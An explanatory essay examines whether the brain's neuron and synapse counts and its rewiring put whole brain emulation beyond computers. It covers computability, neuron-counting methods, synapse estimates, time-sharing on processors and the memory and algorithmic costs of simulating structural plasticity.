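# Does the number of neurons and connections in the human brain put its emulation beyond the reach of computers?

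## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from the University of Oxford, describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human being. A common objection is that nobody ever will, because the brain has around a trillion parts that constantly rewire themselves, and no computer hardware does that. People who make this objection conclude that software cannot emulate a brain, and that artificial intelligence (AI) with human abilities must be a long way off.

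A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells through branching input fibres (dendrites). When enough of them arrive together, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre (the axon). A synapse, or connection, is a contact through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to produce its own spike.

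Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Neuroscientists call this change synaptic plasticity. Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones, which is called structural plasticity, or rewiring in the strict sense. Popular writing tends not to distinguish the two. For instance, IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* describes connections that "constantly form, strengthen, weaken, and dissolve".

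Two measures of a computer's performance matter here, FLOP/s and memory bandwidth. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory or write to it. A computer with high FLOP/s can still run slowly if its arithmetic circuits have to wait for data from memory. Models of neurons are prone to this because a single spike may require the program to look up thousands of synapses and do very little arithmetic on each. For models the size of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing power.

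### The argument and its sources

The version with a trillion parts seems to have no canonical author. It circulates in magazine columns, blog posts and forum threads, and most writers rely on either the brain's scale or its rewiring. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett makes the rewiring objection in *Here's why we'll never be able to build a brain*: "A computer is built from static parts, whereas your brain constantly rewires itself". Her article is less absolute than its headline, because she ends by allowing that engineers may one day give a computer something enough like a body to regulate, which she thinks today's machines lack. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) makes the related point that the brain has no separate hardware and software.

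Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The brain has about a trillion parts.
2. These parts constantly rewire themselves.
3. A machine that emulates the brain must match both the number of parts and the rewiring physically, in its own circuits.
4. No machine can do so.
5. Therefore software cannot emulate a brain.
6. Therefore human-level AI is distant.

The argument's opening figure of a trillion matches neither the 86 billion neurons nor the around 600 trillion synapses given in the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain*. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. The brain does rewire itself, and it is fair to say that an ordinary processor's wiring is fixed when it is made. The weak points are the demand that a computer physically match the brain and the last step, from emulation to AI.

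### Building a network and describing one

One way to make a network of neurons out of electronics is to build a circuit for each neuron and a wire for each connection. Some neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are designed to run networks of spiking neurons, partly do this. In a machine built entirely this way, each new connection would need a new wire.

The other way is to describe the network in memory. A program stores a record for every neuron and connection, along with a rule for updating the records from one moment to the next. The processor fetches some records, applies the rule, writes the results back and moves on to the next batch. One circuit can serve millions of model neurons in turn, so the machine can have fewer circuits than the brain has cells. To change a connection, the program changes its entry in memory.

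Emulators of this kind are everyday software. *How to Upload a Mind in Three Not-So-Easy Steps*, an explainer on brain emulation, gives the example of a laptop that can run a handheld console's games without containing any of the console's chips. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, such a program reproduces what the original processor and memory do to the stored information, but not the electronics of the components.

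Emulation therefore does not, as a general rule, require a physical match. Barrett is right that a computer's parts are static, but she compares the brain with the chip. The brain's wiring should instead be compared with the contents of the computer's memory, which change all the time. A defender of the argument can still claim that the brain does something that no description in memory captures, or that no practical description captures. Those two claims need separate treatment.

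### What universality does and does not guarantee

In the 1930s Alan Turing defined an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can carry out the computations of any other if its tape contains the other machine's table. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their finite memory, so any of them can run any program that another can, given enough time and storage.

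Sandberg and Bostrom extend the argument to brains using the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is such a function, a Turing machine can compute it too. They add that this would not show that the computation is feasible.

The Church-Turing thesis is also less secure than popular accounts suggest. Copeland and Shagrir explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that Turing and his contemporary Alonzo Church were concerned with what a human clerk can work out by rote. Much stronger claims about physics came decades later, and nobody knows whether any of them is true. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the original thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain the mind. The case for emulation therefore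 includes an empirical assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom list openly: either brain activity is computable, or its uncomputable aspects have no functionally relevant effect on behaviour.

The brain's parts all work at once, while a Turing machine takes one step at a time, but parallel operation alone does not put a system beyond a computer's reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes a 1980 result by the logician Robin Gandy. He stated four axioms for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices and proved that a Turing machine can simulate every device that satisfies them, however many of its parts operate in parallel. The proof does not directly cover brains, which are noisy and may not be discrete.

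Chaos raises a subtler difficulty. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can form such a system. So no model will match a particular brain spike for spike for long. They answer that the brain is noisy anyway and works despite the noise. If a model's errors stay smaller than that noise, its activity is practically indistinguishable from activity the original brain could have produced.

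Universality puts no limit on how long a computation takes. A program that needed a thousand years to emulate one second of brain activity would still satisfy Turing's result. Computer scientists have a stronger conjecture, the extended Church-Turing thesis, that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any reasonable model of computation. "Efficiently" here means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial of the original running time, such as its square or cube. Copeland and Shagrir report a disputed counterexample from quantum computing. Even if the conjecture holds, an emulation could be too slow to be practical, since squaring a billion steps gives a billion billion. Only estimates of the emulation's actual workload can settle whether it is practical.

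### Simulation and emulation

The workload depends on what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches the target system's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside the model. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics as the target system, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

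Sandberg and Bostrom, from whom the distinction comes, also give it a mathematical form. Let a system have a state *x*(*t*) that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let a second rule *g* turn the state into outputs:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, whatever it is made of, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, given the same inputs and a matching starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

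Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

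Their standard for a "minimal brain emulation" gives the rewiring objection some force. It requires a complete and accurate map of the connections and full plasticity, "including growth and pruning of connections". A model with fixed wiring, however large, falls at the simulation end of their plasticity scale. Even a model that meets the whole standard is only a candidate, since its accuracy is a separate question. But these requirements apply to the model rather than the chip it runs on, so a program that adds and deletes records of connections can satisfy the plasticity requirement on a chip that never changes.

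### Three different conclusions

Writers who use the argument draw at least three conclusions from it, often in the same breath. Each needs its own premises.

**Emulation is impossible in principle.** The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis takes this position in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013): "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it". For this to be true, some process in the brain would have to be uncomputable and affect behaviour. The number of parts does not show this, because a trillion and 600 trillion are both finite. Rewiring does not show it either, unless the rule that governs it is uncomputable. The failure of present methods is not evidence of uncomputability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, warns against calling a piece of physics noncomputable merely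 because the first method of simulating it did not work.

**Emulation is impractical on foreseeable machines.** In this version of the argument, the brain's scale and rewiring matter because they increase the resources an emulation needs. Every part takes up memory, every update takes operations and bandwidth, and every change of wiring means more data to rewrite. The argument no longer requires a physical match between computer and brain. It instead requires the quantitative premise that emulation at the necessary level of detail would take more resources than computer builders are likely to be able to provide.

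The most careful defence of a conclusion like this comes from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. She sets aside what is computable in principle and asks whether any formal description of the brain is both rich enough to account for all its known functional capacities and feasible to implement in a fundamentally different material. She thinks none is, because artificial neural networks are feasible but leave out the brain's chemical signalling, and a description that included it would take too many resources to run.

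Chirimuuta expects the chemistry to matter because nervous systems evolved under tight limits on energy, and a brain whose fine material details played no part in its signalling would have wasted capacity it needed. This is a good reason to think that the brain uses its chemistry, but a weaker reason to think that a model must reproduce it molecule by molecule, since a cell may use an elaborate reaction to hold a quantity that a program can store as one number. Chirimuuta grants that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a model can leave out. She also leaves open how much computation it would take to model the chemical signalling in a circuit, and whether emulation is impractical depends on that figure.

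**Human-level AI is impractical.** This conclusion needs everything the second one does, plus the premise that AI must emulate a brain to reach human ability, which popular versions of the argument rarely state. The blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* comes close to stating it. Its author, who disclaims expertise in AI engineering, suggests that a brain unable to rewire itself could not make creative leaps, and that AI with a fixed architecture may therefore fail to match human thinking and research. This is a conjecture about which abilities depend on rewiring, so the size of the brain is not evidence for it, and supporting it would require evidence of what AI systems can and cannot do.

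Several critics of brain emulation on digital hardware do not take this last step. Chirimuuta judges "human-like" general intelligence infeasible on digital machines, but she uses the term to mean the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She does not rule out that artificial networks have, or will have, an alien form of information processing that deserves to be called intelligence. Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, a preprint on hardware barriers to emulation, also allows that AI may not need brain-like hardware. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes the field as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

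The argument could also apply to AI under a weaker premise, that a machine needs about as much computation as the brain performs, whether or not it emulates the brain. The number of synapses and the rate of spikes would then be used to estimate that computation in FLOP/s. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, the journalist John Horgan gives the simplest such estimate. Assuming one spike per second at each synapse, the brain performs at least a quadrillion operations per second. Horgan distrusts this figure because the brain may also process information at levels above and below the synapse. He also notes that enthusiasts use it to argue that computers will soon overtake us.

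## How many parts does the brain have?

The argument's figure of one trillion is about twelve times too high for neurons, if the brain has 86 billion of them, and at least a hundred times too low for synapses, for which estimates run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The synapse estimates are less reliable, because researchers have never counted all the synapses in a human brain. They have counted the neurons, but only in a handful of whole brains.

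### Neurons

The older way to count brain cells is to cut the brain into thin sections, count the cells in a sample of them under a microscope, and scale up. This is hard to do well for a whole brain because neuron density varies so much between regions. Figures in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) imply that the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, holds about 35 times as many neurons per gram as the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer.

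The figure of 86 billion comes from a newer method, the isotropic fractionator, which gets around the uneven density. As *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes it, researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent and shake the liquid until the cell nuclei are evenly spread. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye and count those in small samples to get the total number of cells. They then find what fraction of the nuclei contain NeuN, a protein that marks neurons.

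The method assumes that every cell ends up in the soup and has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* states, and it works only if both assumptions hold. Some types of neuron lack NeuN, though *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* treats them as too few to affect the totals. The method's results are comparable to those from carefully counting cells in tissue sections.

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported the first direct count for the whole human brain, an average of 86 billion neurons in four men. Herculano-Houzel puts 69 billion of these in the cerebellum, which makes up 10% of the brain's mass, and only 16 billion in the cortex, which makes up 82%. The rest of the brain has about a billion. The cortical figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

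Four brains are a small sample. The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, works out how little they can establish about people in general. The four counts have a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion,

where 3.182 is the statistical multiplier for a sample of four. So the average for men could plausibly lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found, by the neuroscientist Roberto Lent's group, used the same method on five elderly women. It gave an average of 67 billion and an interval of 61 to 73 billion.

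Nobody has explained the gap between the two studies. The women's brains were lighter, and if neuron number rose in proportion to weight, correcting for this would raise their average to about 79 billion. But within the group of five, the heavier brains did not have more neurons. Age or unnoticed differences in how the two teams prepared the tissue might contribute. Lent (2025) defends the familiar number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stresses how difficult post-mortem research on human brains is, though he too recommends using such estimates cautiously.

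Goriely is right that the data do not support a figure as exact as 86 billion, but the dispute matters little to the argument about emulation. The two intervals together span 61 to 99 billion, so a trillion would be ten to sixteen times too high. Some estimates from tissue sections are larger, and Herculano-Houzel notes that combining them would give a total of over 120 billion, which is still only about an eighth of a trillion.

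### The trillion glia

The figure of a trillion appears in the literature for two different kinds of cell. According to Goriely, published estimates of the number of neurons went from 3 billion in 1895 to "a puzzling 1 trillion" in 1981, then settled at 100 billion around 1991 without any clear study to support that figure. In IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have*, a neuroscientist recalls naming a textbook *One Hundred Billion Neurons*, after which a junior colleague asked what the evidence was. A search of the literature found no sound experimental basis for the number, and estimates that ranged from 75 to 125 billion.

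The other trillion refers to glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which among other things insulate axons and regulate the chemical surroundings of neurons. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) traces how scientists came to believe that the brain had ten glia for every neuron, and so about a trillion, a belief that lasted half a century. The paper's review of the original evidence found that microscope studies had always supported a ratio of about one to one, with 40 to 130 billion glia. The isotropic fractionator gives fewer than 100 billion.

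Glia do outnumber neurons by ten to one or more in a few places. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, has 17 glia per neuron. But Herculano-Houzel points out that the grey matter of the cortex has fewer than two glia per neuron, and that neurons outnumber glia by at least 25 to one in the cerebellum. For the whole brain to average ten to one, the remaining regions would have to contain nearly a trillion glia in less than 10% of the brain's mass.

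The correction has not persuaded everyone. In Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, the glia researcher Ben Barres maintained that glia make up at least 80% of the brain's cells, based on calculations about DNA levels in the developing brain. At exactly 80%, there would be four glia per neuron, or about 340 billion glia, which is about a third of the traditional number. The old claim also still appears in popular writing, such as Discover's *The Dark Matter of the Human Brain*, which gives "about a trillion glia". People who use the emulation argument rarely say which parts they are counting, so their trillion may come from either claim. On current evidence, the brain has about 170 billion cells of all kinds.

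### Synapses

Dissolving a brain destroys its synapses, so the isotropic fractionator cannot count them. Researchers instead count synapses in small pieces of tissue, work out an average per neuron or per cubic millimetre, and multiply by the total number of neurons or the total volume.

*Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* uses an average of 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron and arrives at 150 trillion synapses. This implies about 21 billion cortical neurons, the highest of the three averages above. With 16 billion neurons, the same method gives 112 trillion synapses. Both totals exclude the rest of the brain.

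Higher totals come from applying a cortical average to every neuron. *Topological Properties of Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks* uses about ten thousand synapses per neuron, which would make 860 trillion for 86 billion neurons. This is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive input from only a few fibres each. The round figure of "a quadrillion synapses", which Aberlin repeats in *Special Delivery*, would need an even higher average of nearly 12,000 per neuron.

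An estimate can also count every synapse twice, once for the neuron that sends the signal and once for the neuron that receives it. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron for this reason. Halving is correct if the average number of synapses per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but not if it includes only one kind. Confusing the two can make the total wrong by a factor of two, apart from any biological uncertainty.

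In 2024 researchers at Harvard University and Google published a reconstruction of the largest detailed sample of human tissue, about one cubic millimetre of cortex removed during surgery on a patient with epilepsy. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. *Multiscale Mechanobiology* gives the cortex an area of 1,820 square centimetres and an average thickness of 2.7 millimetres, so its volume is about 490,000 cubic millimetres. If the whole cortex were as dense as the sample, it would have about 74 trillion synapses. One fragment from one patient cannot represent every region, but the result is close to the bottom of the usual range. The evidence from the cortex therefore fits a total in the low hundreds of trillions better than a full quadrillion.

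If "parts" means synapses, correcting the figure of a trillion helps the argument, because the brain has at least a hundred times more parts than the first premise claims. How much this matters depends on how many parts each piece of hardware can handle.

### One processor core, thousands of neurons

Computer circuits are much faster than neurons, so one circuit can simulate many neurons in turn, which computer scientists call time-sharing. A neuron fires about once a second on average, the rate Horgan assumed in his estimate, and each spike lasts about a millisecond. Models commonly update each neuron about a thousand times a second, which is often enough to follow this activity. A processor core, a unit of a processor that can run its own sequence of instructions, takes billions of steps a second. At two billion, a core has two million steps between one update of a neuron and the next,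 which it can use to update other neurons.

*CerebroSim*, a preprint by Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation ran on 11.2 million cores, so each core handled about 7,700 neurons and 8.9 million synapses. It used point neurons, which are simplified model neurons that have no spatial shape and need only a few equations.

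To keep up with a real brain, such a core would have to make 7.7 million neuron updates each second. If every neuron fired once in that second, it would also have to pass spikes across 8.9 million synapses. At two billion steps a second, the core would have about 120 steps for each of these nearly 17 million operations. Updating a point neuron takes only a few additions and multiplications, plus a check on whether the neuron should fire, so the arithmetic fits comfortably. Time-sharing also benefits from the brain's low activity. Feng and colleagues note that most neurons are silent in most steps of the simulation, and a silent neuron has no spikes to deliver.

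Several things can reduce this margin. The core can lose more than 120 steps waiting for a synapse's record to arrive from main memory. Many simulations also use time steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which require ten times as many neuron updates as one-millisecond steps. More detailed model neurons need more computation at each update. If the core can't finish its work in time, the simulation still runs, but it takes more than a second to simulate a second of brain activity.

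Feng and colleagues' results show this trade. They also ran the whole model on a quarter as many cores, with about 30,700 neurons on each. The larger set of cores ran the same model about 3.8 times as fast, close to the ideal factor of four.

The model's memory requirements set a minimum number of machines. One core can simulate many neurons in turn, but the computer has to store each neuron's current state while the core works on the others. It also has to keep a lasting record of the strength of each synapse that changes through learning. Emulating the brain's many parts therefore takes a lot of memory, but not a separate processor for each part.

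### Why a transistor is not a neuron

Some people compare the brain's neurons with a chip's transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up its circuits. By that count, computers passed the brain some time ago. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate introduced the same year, has four trillion.

Comparing the number of transistors in a computer with the number of neurons in the brain doesn't settle whether the computer could emulate the brain, because a neuron does much more than a transistor. A transistor in a digital circuit is either on or off, depending on the voltage at one input. A neuron combines signals from up to thousands of synapses, each with its own strength, and its response also depends on the signals it received recently. Standard on-chip memory uses six transistors to store one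 bit, so it needs nearly 200 to store one 32-bit number, such as a model neuron's voltage. The circuits that add and multiply such numbers need many more.

Speed, however, favors the computer. A transistor in a processor can switch billions of times a second, and the same arithmetic circuit can do the calculations for thousands of model neurons in turn. No fixed number of transistors equals a neuron, because the number depends on the model, how fast it has to run and how many neurons share each circuit.

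Memory chips show even more clearly that counting parts is a weak measure. Main memory stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. The machines that ran Feng and colleagues' full simulation had 576 gigabytes of memory each, or about 85 quadrillion bits altogether, which is 850 memory cells for every synapse in the model. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more memory cells than the brain has neurons, but it cannot emulate a brain.

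## Does a computer have to rewire itself to emulate a brain that does?

A computer can emulate the brain's rewiring without changing its own wiring, by editing the entries in memory that represent the connections. These edits require little computation, even if we assume the brain rewires itself very quickly. Working out which edits to make is harder, as is keeping a very large model organised while its connections change.

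### What changes in a living brain, and how fast

Neurons signal to each other within milliseconds. The strength of a synapse can change within seconds or minutes of a burst of activity, and the change may fade after a few hours or last much longer. Synapses usually form and disappear more slowly. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives a timescale of hours, days or more, but also cites experiments in which strong stimulation produced new synapses within a few minutes.

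Most excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, sit on tiny bumps on the dendrites called dendritic spines. Researchers estimate synapse turnover by tracking these spines in living animals. They repeatedly image the same stretch of dendrite over days or weeks to see which spines have appeared or disappeared, using a two-photon microscope, which can image fluorescent cells below the brain's surface.

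Measurements of how long spines last vary a great deal, as in two 2002 mouse studies that Fauth and colleagues cite. Joshua Trachtenberg's team found that about half the spines in the barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers, lasted at least a month, and the rest lasted a few days or less. Jaime Grutzendler's team found that about 96% of spines in the visual cortex of adult mice were still in place after a month. The teams studied different regions and also prepared the skull differently. Trachtenberg's team replaced a piece of bone with glass, while Grutzendler's only thinned the bone, which disturbs the tissue less.

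Very roughly, the visual cortex lost a little over 0.1% of its spines a day, and the barrel cortex replaced about 17% a day if its short-lived spines lasted three days on average. The calculation below assumes 5% a day for the whole human brain, which falls within this wide range, but the range comes from mice. Spines are also an imperfect guide to synapses. Fauth and colleagues describe experiments with magnetic stimulation in which electrical recordings hinted at new synapses but imaging found no increase in spines.

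Turnover is uneven, which matters for a model. Large spines, which tend to carry strong synapses, survive longer than small ones, and the longer a spine has lasted, the more likely it is to persist. Axons and dendrites barely change shape in a healthy adult, so a new synapse can form only where an axon already passes close to a dendrite.

### How a program stores a connection

A typical record for one connection holds the target neuron, the strength of the synapse and the delay before a spike arrives. The program groups these records by the neuron that sends the spikes. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (Knight, Senk and Nowotny, 2025) describes such a layout in GeNN, a simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Each neuron has a row of slots, one per outgoing connection, with some spare slots at the end.

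An invented network of five neurons, A to E, might look like this in memory:

| Sending neuron | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to B, strength 0.5, 1 ms | to D, strength 0.2, 3 ms | empty |
| B | to C, strength 0.8, 2 ms | empty | empty |
| C | to A, strength 0.4, 2 ms | to D, strength 0.6, 1 ms | to E, strength 0.3, 2 ms |
| D | to E, strength 0.7, 1 ms | empty | empty |
| E | to A, strength 0.1, 4 ms | to B, strength 0.9, 2 ms | empty |

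Suppose that A loses its synapse onto B and grows a new one onto E. The program copies the last record in A's row, the one for D, over the record for B. That frees slot 2, where the program writes a record for E. A's row now reads:

| Sending neuron | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to D, strength 0.2, 3 ms | to E, strength 0.1, 2 ms | empty |

The other four rows stay the same. The next time A spikes, the program reads this row and delivers the spike to D and E instead of B and D. The order of the records doesn't matter, so the program never has to shift a whole row to close a gap, and because there are spare slots, it doesn't have to request new memory for each new synapse.

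A program could also avoid adding and removing records by holding one for every possible pair of neurons and setting the strength to zero wherever there is no synapse. Fauth and colleagues note that a synapse of zero strength is, to a first approximation, functionally the same as no synapse. The simulator Brian 2 works a little like this, in that it can change the status of synapses it already holds but cannot add or remove them during a run. The approach suits small networks, but 86 billion neurons form more than 7 billion trillion possible pairs, nearly all of them unconnected.

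Many modellers have taken the same equivalence as a reason to ignore rewiring and study only changes in strength. Fauth and colleagues think this goes too far, because two networks that match at one moment may later differ. Synapses use energy and a brain can maintain only so many, so it has to give some up to try others. A model that only adjusts the strengths of its original synapses can't exchange them for new ones.

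### Neuromorphic chips and reconfigurable chips

In practice, neuromorphic chips also keep their connections in memory, so they don't need physical rewiring. SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, consists of many small, fairly ordinary processor cores. When a model neuron spikes, its core sends out a short message with that neuron's number. Routers look up the number in a table to find where to forward the message, and the receiving core looks it up again to find the right synapses. Software rewires the model by changing these routing tables and synapse lists. Knight and colleagues report that an earlier team ran a rewiring model on SpiNNaker in real time, and *Efficient Reward-Based Structural Plasticity on a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2019) extended the work to the machine's successor.

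BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, comes closer to a physical copy, because it has analogue circuits for its neurons and synapses. Each synapse circuit stores a label that determines which sending neuron it responds to. A small digital processor on the same chip can change the label so that the circuit responds to a different neuron, but the number of synapse circuits is fixed.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can change after manufacture. It has a grid of logic blocks joined by wires and electronic switches, which are set by a configuration stored on the chip. Loading a new configuration changes which blocks are connected, so an FPGA can rewire itself in a more literal sense than an ordinary processor can. An engineer could in principle give every synapse its own path through the switches and load a new configuration whenever a synapse formed,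 but changing one entry in a table of connections is far quicker and has the same effect on the model. Fauth and colleagues mention one system in which an FPGA serves as a co-processor that handles the rewiring for a chip of analogue neurons.

### What the edits cost

Suppose that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and replaces 5% of them each day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a real-time emulation would have to make

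100 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 58 million replacements per second.

If each record takes 16 bytes (eight for the target and four each for the strength and delay), writing the new records takes

58 million × 16 bytes ≈ 0.93 gigabytes per second.

A laptop's memory can handle tens of gigabytes per second. The program also has to read rows and move records around, so the actual memory traffic would be somewhat higher than for the new records alone, but still well within the memory's capacity. Even at 17% a day, the high estimate from the barrel cortex, the new records would need only about 3 gigabytes per second. A human-scale emulation would also run on thousands of machines at once. Spread over the 18,432 machines that Feng and colleagues used for their 86-billion-neuron simulation, 58 million replacements a second comes to about 3,100 per machine. Each neuron would average one replacement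 every 25 minutes.

Changing the strengths of synapses takes much more work than replacing them. If every neuron fires once a second, the program has to deliver 100 trillion spikes a second across the synapses. If every delivered spike alters its synapse, the program also has to change 100 trillion strengths a second, about 1.7 million times the number of replacements per second. It already has to fetch each synapse's record to deliver the spike, so the extra work is a little arithmetic and writing the new strength back to memory. Learning of this kind therefore takes about as much work as delivering the spikes.

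Changing a synapse can take more work under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a common learning rule in which the change depends on which of the two neurons fired first. Under this rule, a synapse also changes when the receiving neuron fires. The program then has to find all the synapses that lead into that neuron, which are stored under thousands of different senders. GeNN therefore keeps a second index, sorted by receiver, which accounts for a large part of the work of rewiring.

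So a machine that can deliver a brain's spikes in real time has more than enough bandwidth left for rewiring. Whether any machine can deliver spikes that fast is a general question about data movement.

### Finding new partners

Before a program can write a new record, it has to choose the two neurons to connect. Much of the work on large simulations uses a rule by the neuroscientists Markus Butz and Arjen van Ooyen, the Model of Structural Plasticity. Each model neuron has a target level of activity. If it falls below the target, it grows free contacts on its axon and dendrites, and if it rises above the target, it withdraws some. A free axon contact then looks for a free dendrite contact on another neuron, with a preference for nearby ones. Rinke, Butz-Ostendorf and colleagues (2018), in *A scalable algorithm for simulating the structural plasticity of the brain*, give the preference as

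*K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / σ²),

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the searching neuron *j* and the candidate *i*, and σ sets how quickly the preference falls off. The program multiplies this by the number of free contacts that the candidate has, scales the results so that they add up to one, and picks a partner at random with those probabilities.

The simplest version checks every searching neuron against every candidate, so the work grows with the square of the number of neurons. Ten times as many neurons take a hundred times as long, and Rinke and colleagues consider the amount of computation prohibitive beyond about a hundred thousand neurons.

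Rinke and colleagues adapted the Barnes–Hut algorithm, which astronomers use to calculate how stars pull on one another. The algorithm treats a distant cluster of stars as a single object. They divide the model brain into eight boxes, divide each of those into eight smaller ones, and continue until no box holds more than one neuron. For each box, the program stores the number of free dendrite contacts inside and their average position. To find a connection for a neuron, the program starts with the largest box. If a box is too wide relative to its distance from the neuron, the program considers the eight boxes inside it. Otherwise, it treats the whole box as one candidate.

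An astronomer can stop there, because the calculation needs only the combined pull of a distant galaxy. But a synapse must connect to a particular neuron, so when the random choice falls on a box with several neurons, the program repeats the process inside that box until it reaches a single neuron.

This cuts the growth of the work from *n*² to *n* log² *n*. Czappa, Geiß and Wolf (2022) proved in *Simulating Structural Plasticity of the Brain more Scalable than Expected?* that the work grows even more slowly, as *n* log *n*. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 3 trillion steps instead of 7 billion trillion, leaving out constant factors. Rinke and colleagues used the method to simulate a billion neurons, ten thousand times as many as the simple version could handle, and reported no notable loss of accuracy. They extrapolated their running times to 100 billion neurons and called a simulation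 of that size a realistic medium-term target.

After this improvement, communication took much of the remaining time. The boxes are spread over many machines, and a machine that needed to search a box on another machine had to wait for its contents to download. *I Like To Move It* (Czappa, Kaster and Wolf, 2025) replaces the download with a 42-byte request to the machine that holds the box, and that machine finishes the search. This made updates to the connections six times faster.

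The same paper describes a method that speeds up the exchange of spikes by a factor of more than a hundred. The machines share each neuron's firing rate from time to time instead of sending every spike, which changes the results slightly. That change is acceptable for studying how networks grow, but an emulation that has to preserve the timing of individual spikes couldn't use the method.

Emulating a particular brain may require less searching than these simulations do. The simulations start with no synapses, so at first the program has to look for partners for every neuron. In a run with 100,000 neurons, Rinke and colleagues found that the network settled after about 50 minutes of simulated time and then formed few new synapses. An emulation would start from a finished wiring map, close to that settled state. If the map included the shapes of the axons and dendrites, the program could also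 limit each search to the places where they nearly touch, though it would have to store a list of those places.

### Indexes, machines and memory

Knight and colleagues measured how much time rewiring takes in two models. In a network that learns to classify hand gestures, rewiring took 0.5% of the training time. The other model simulates how the brain forms orderly maps, in which neighbouring neurons come to respond to neighbouring points in the input. At its largest size, with 12,544 neurons in each of two layers, updating the connections took about 90% of the running time. The most time-consuming step was rebuilding the index sorted by receiver, which GeNN did from scratch after every round of rewiring.

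We can infer little about emulation from the 90% figure, because the map model rewires much faster than real neurons would. For every 256 neurons in a layer, it made 10 attempts to add or remove a synapse in each simulated millisecond, or about 40 attempts per neuron per second. A real neuron replacing 5% of its synapses a day would replace one every 25 minutes. Some of the rebuilding was also unnecessary. Only about half of the updates changed any connection, and Knight and colleagues point to newer methods that don't need the second index.

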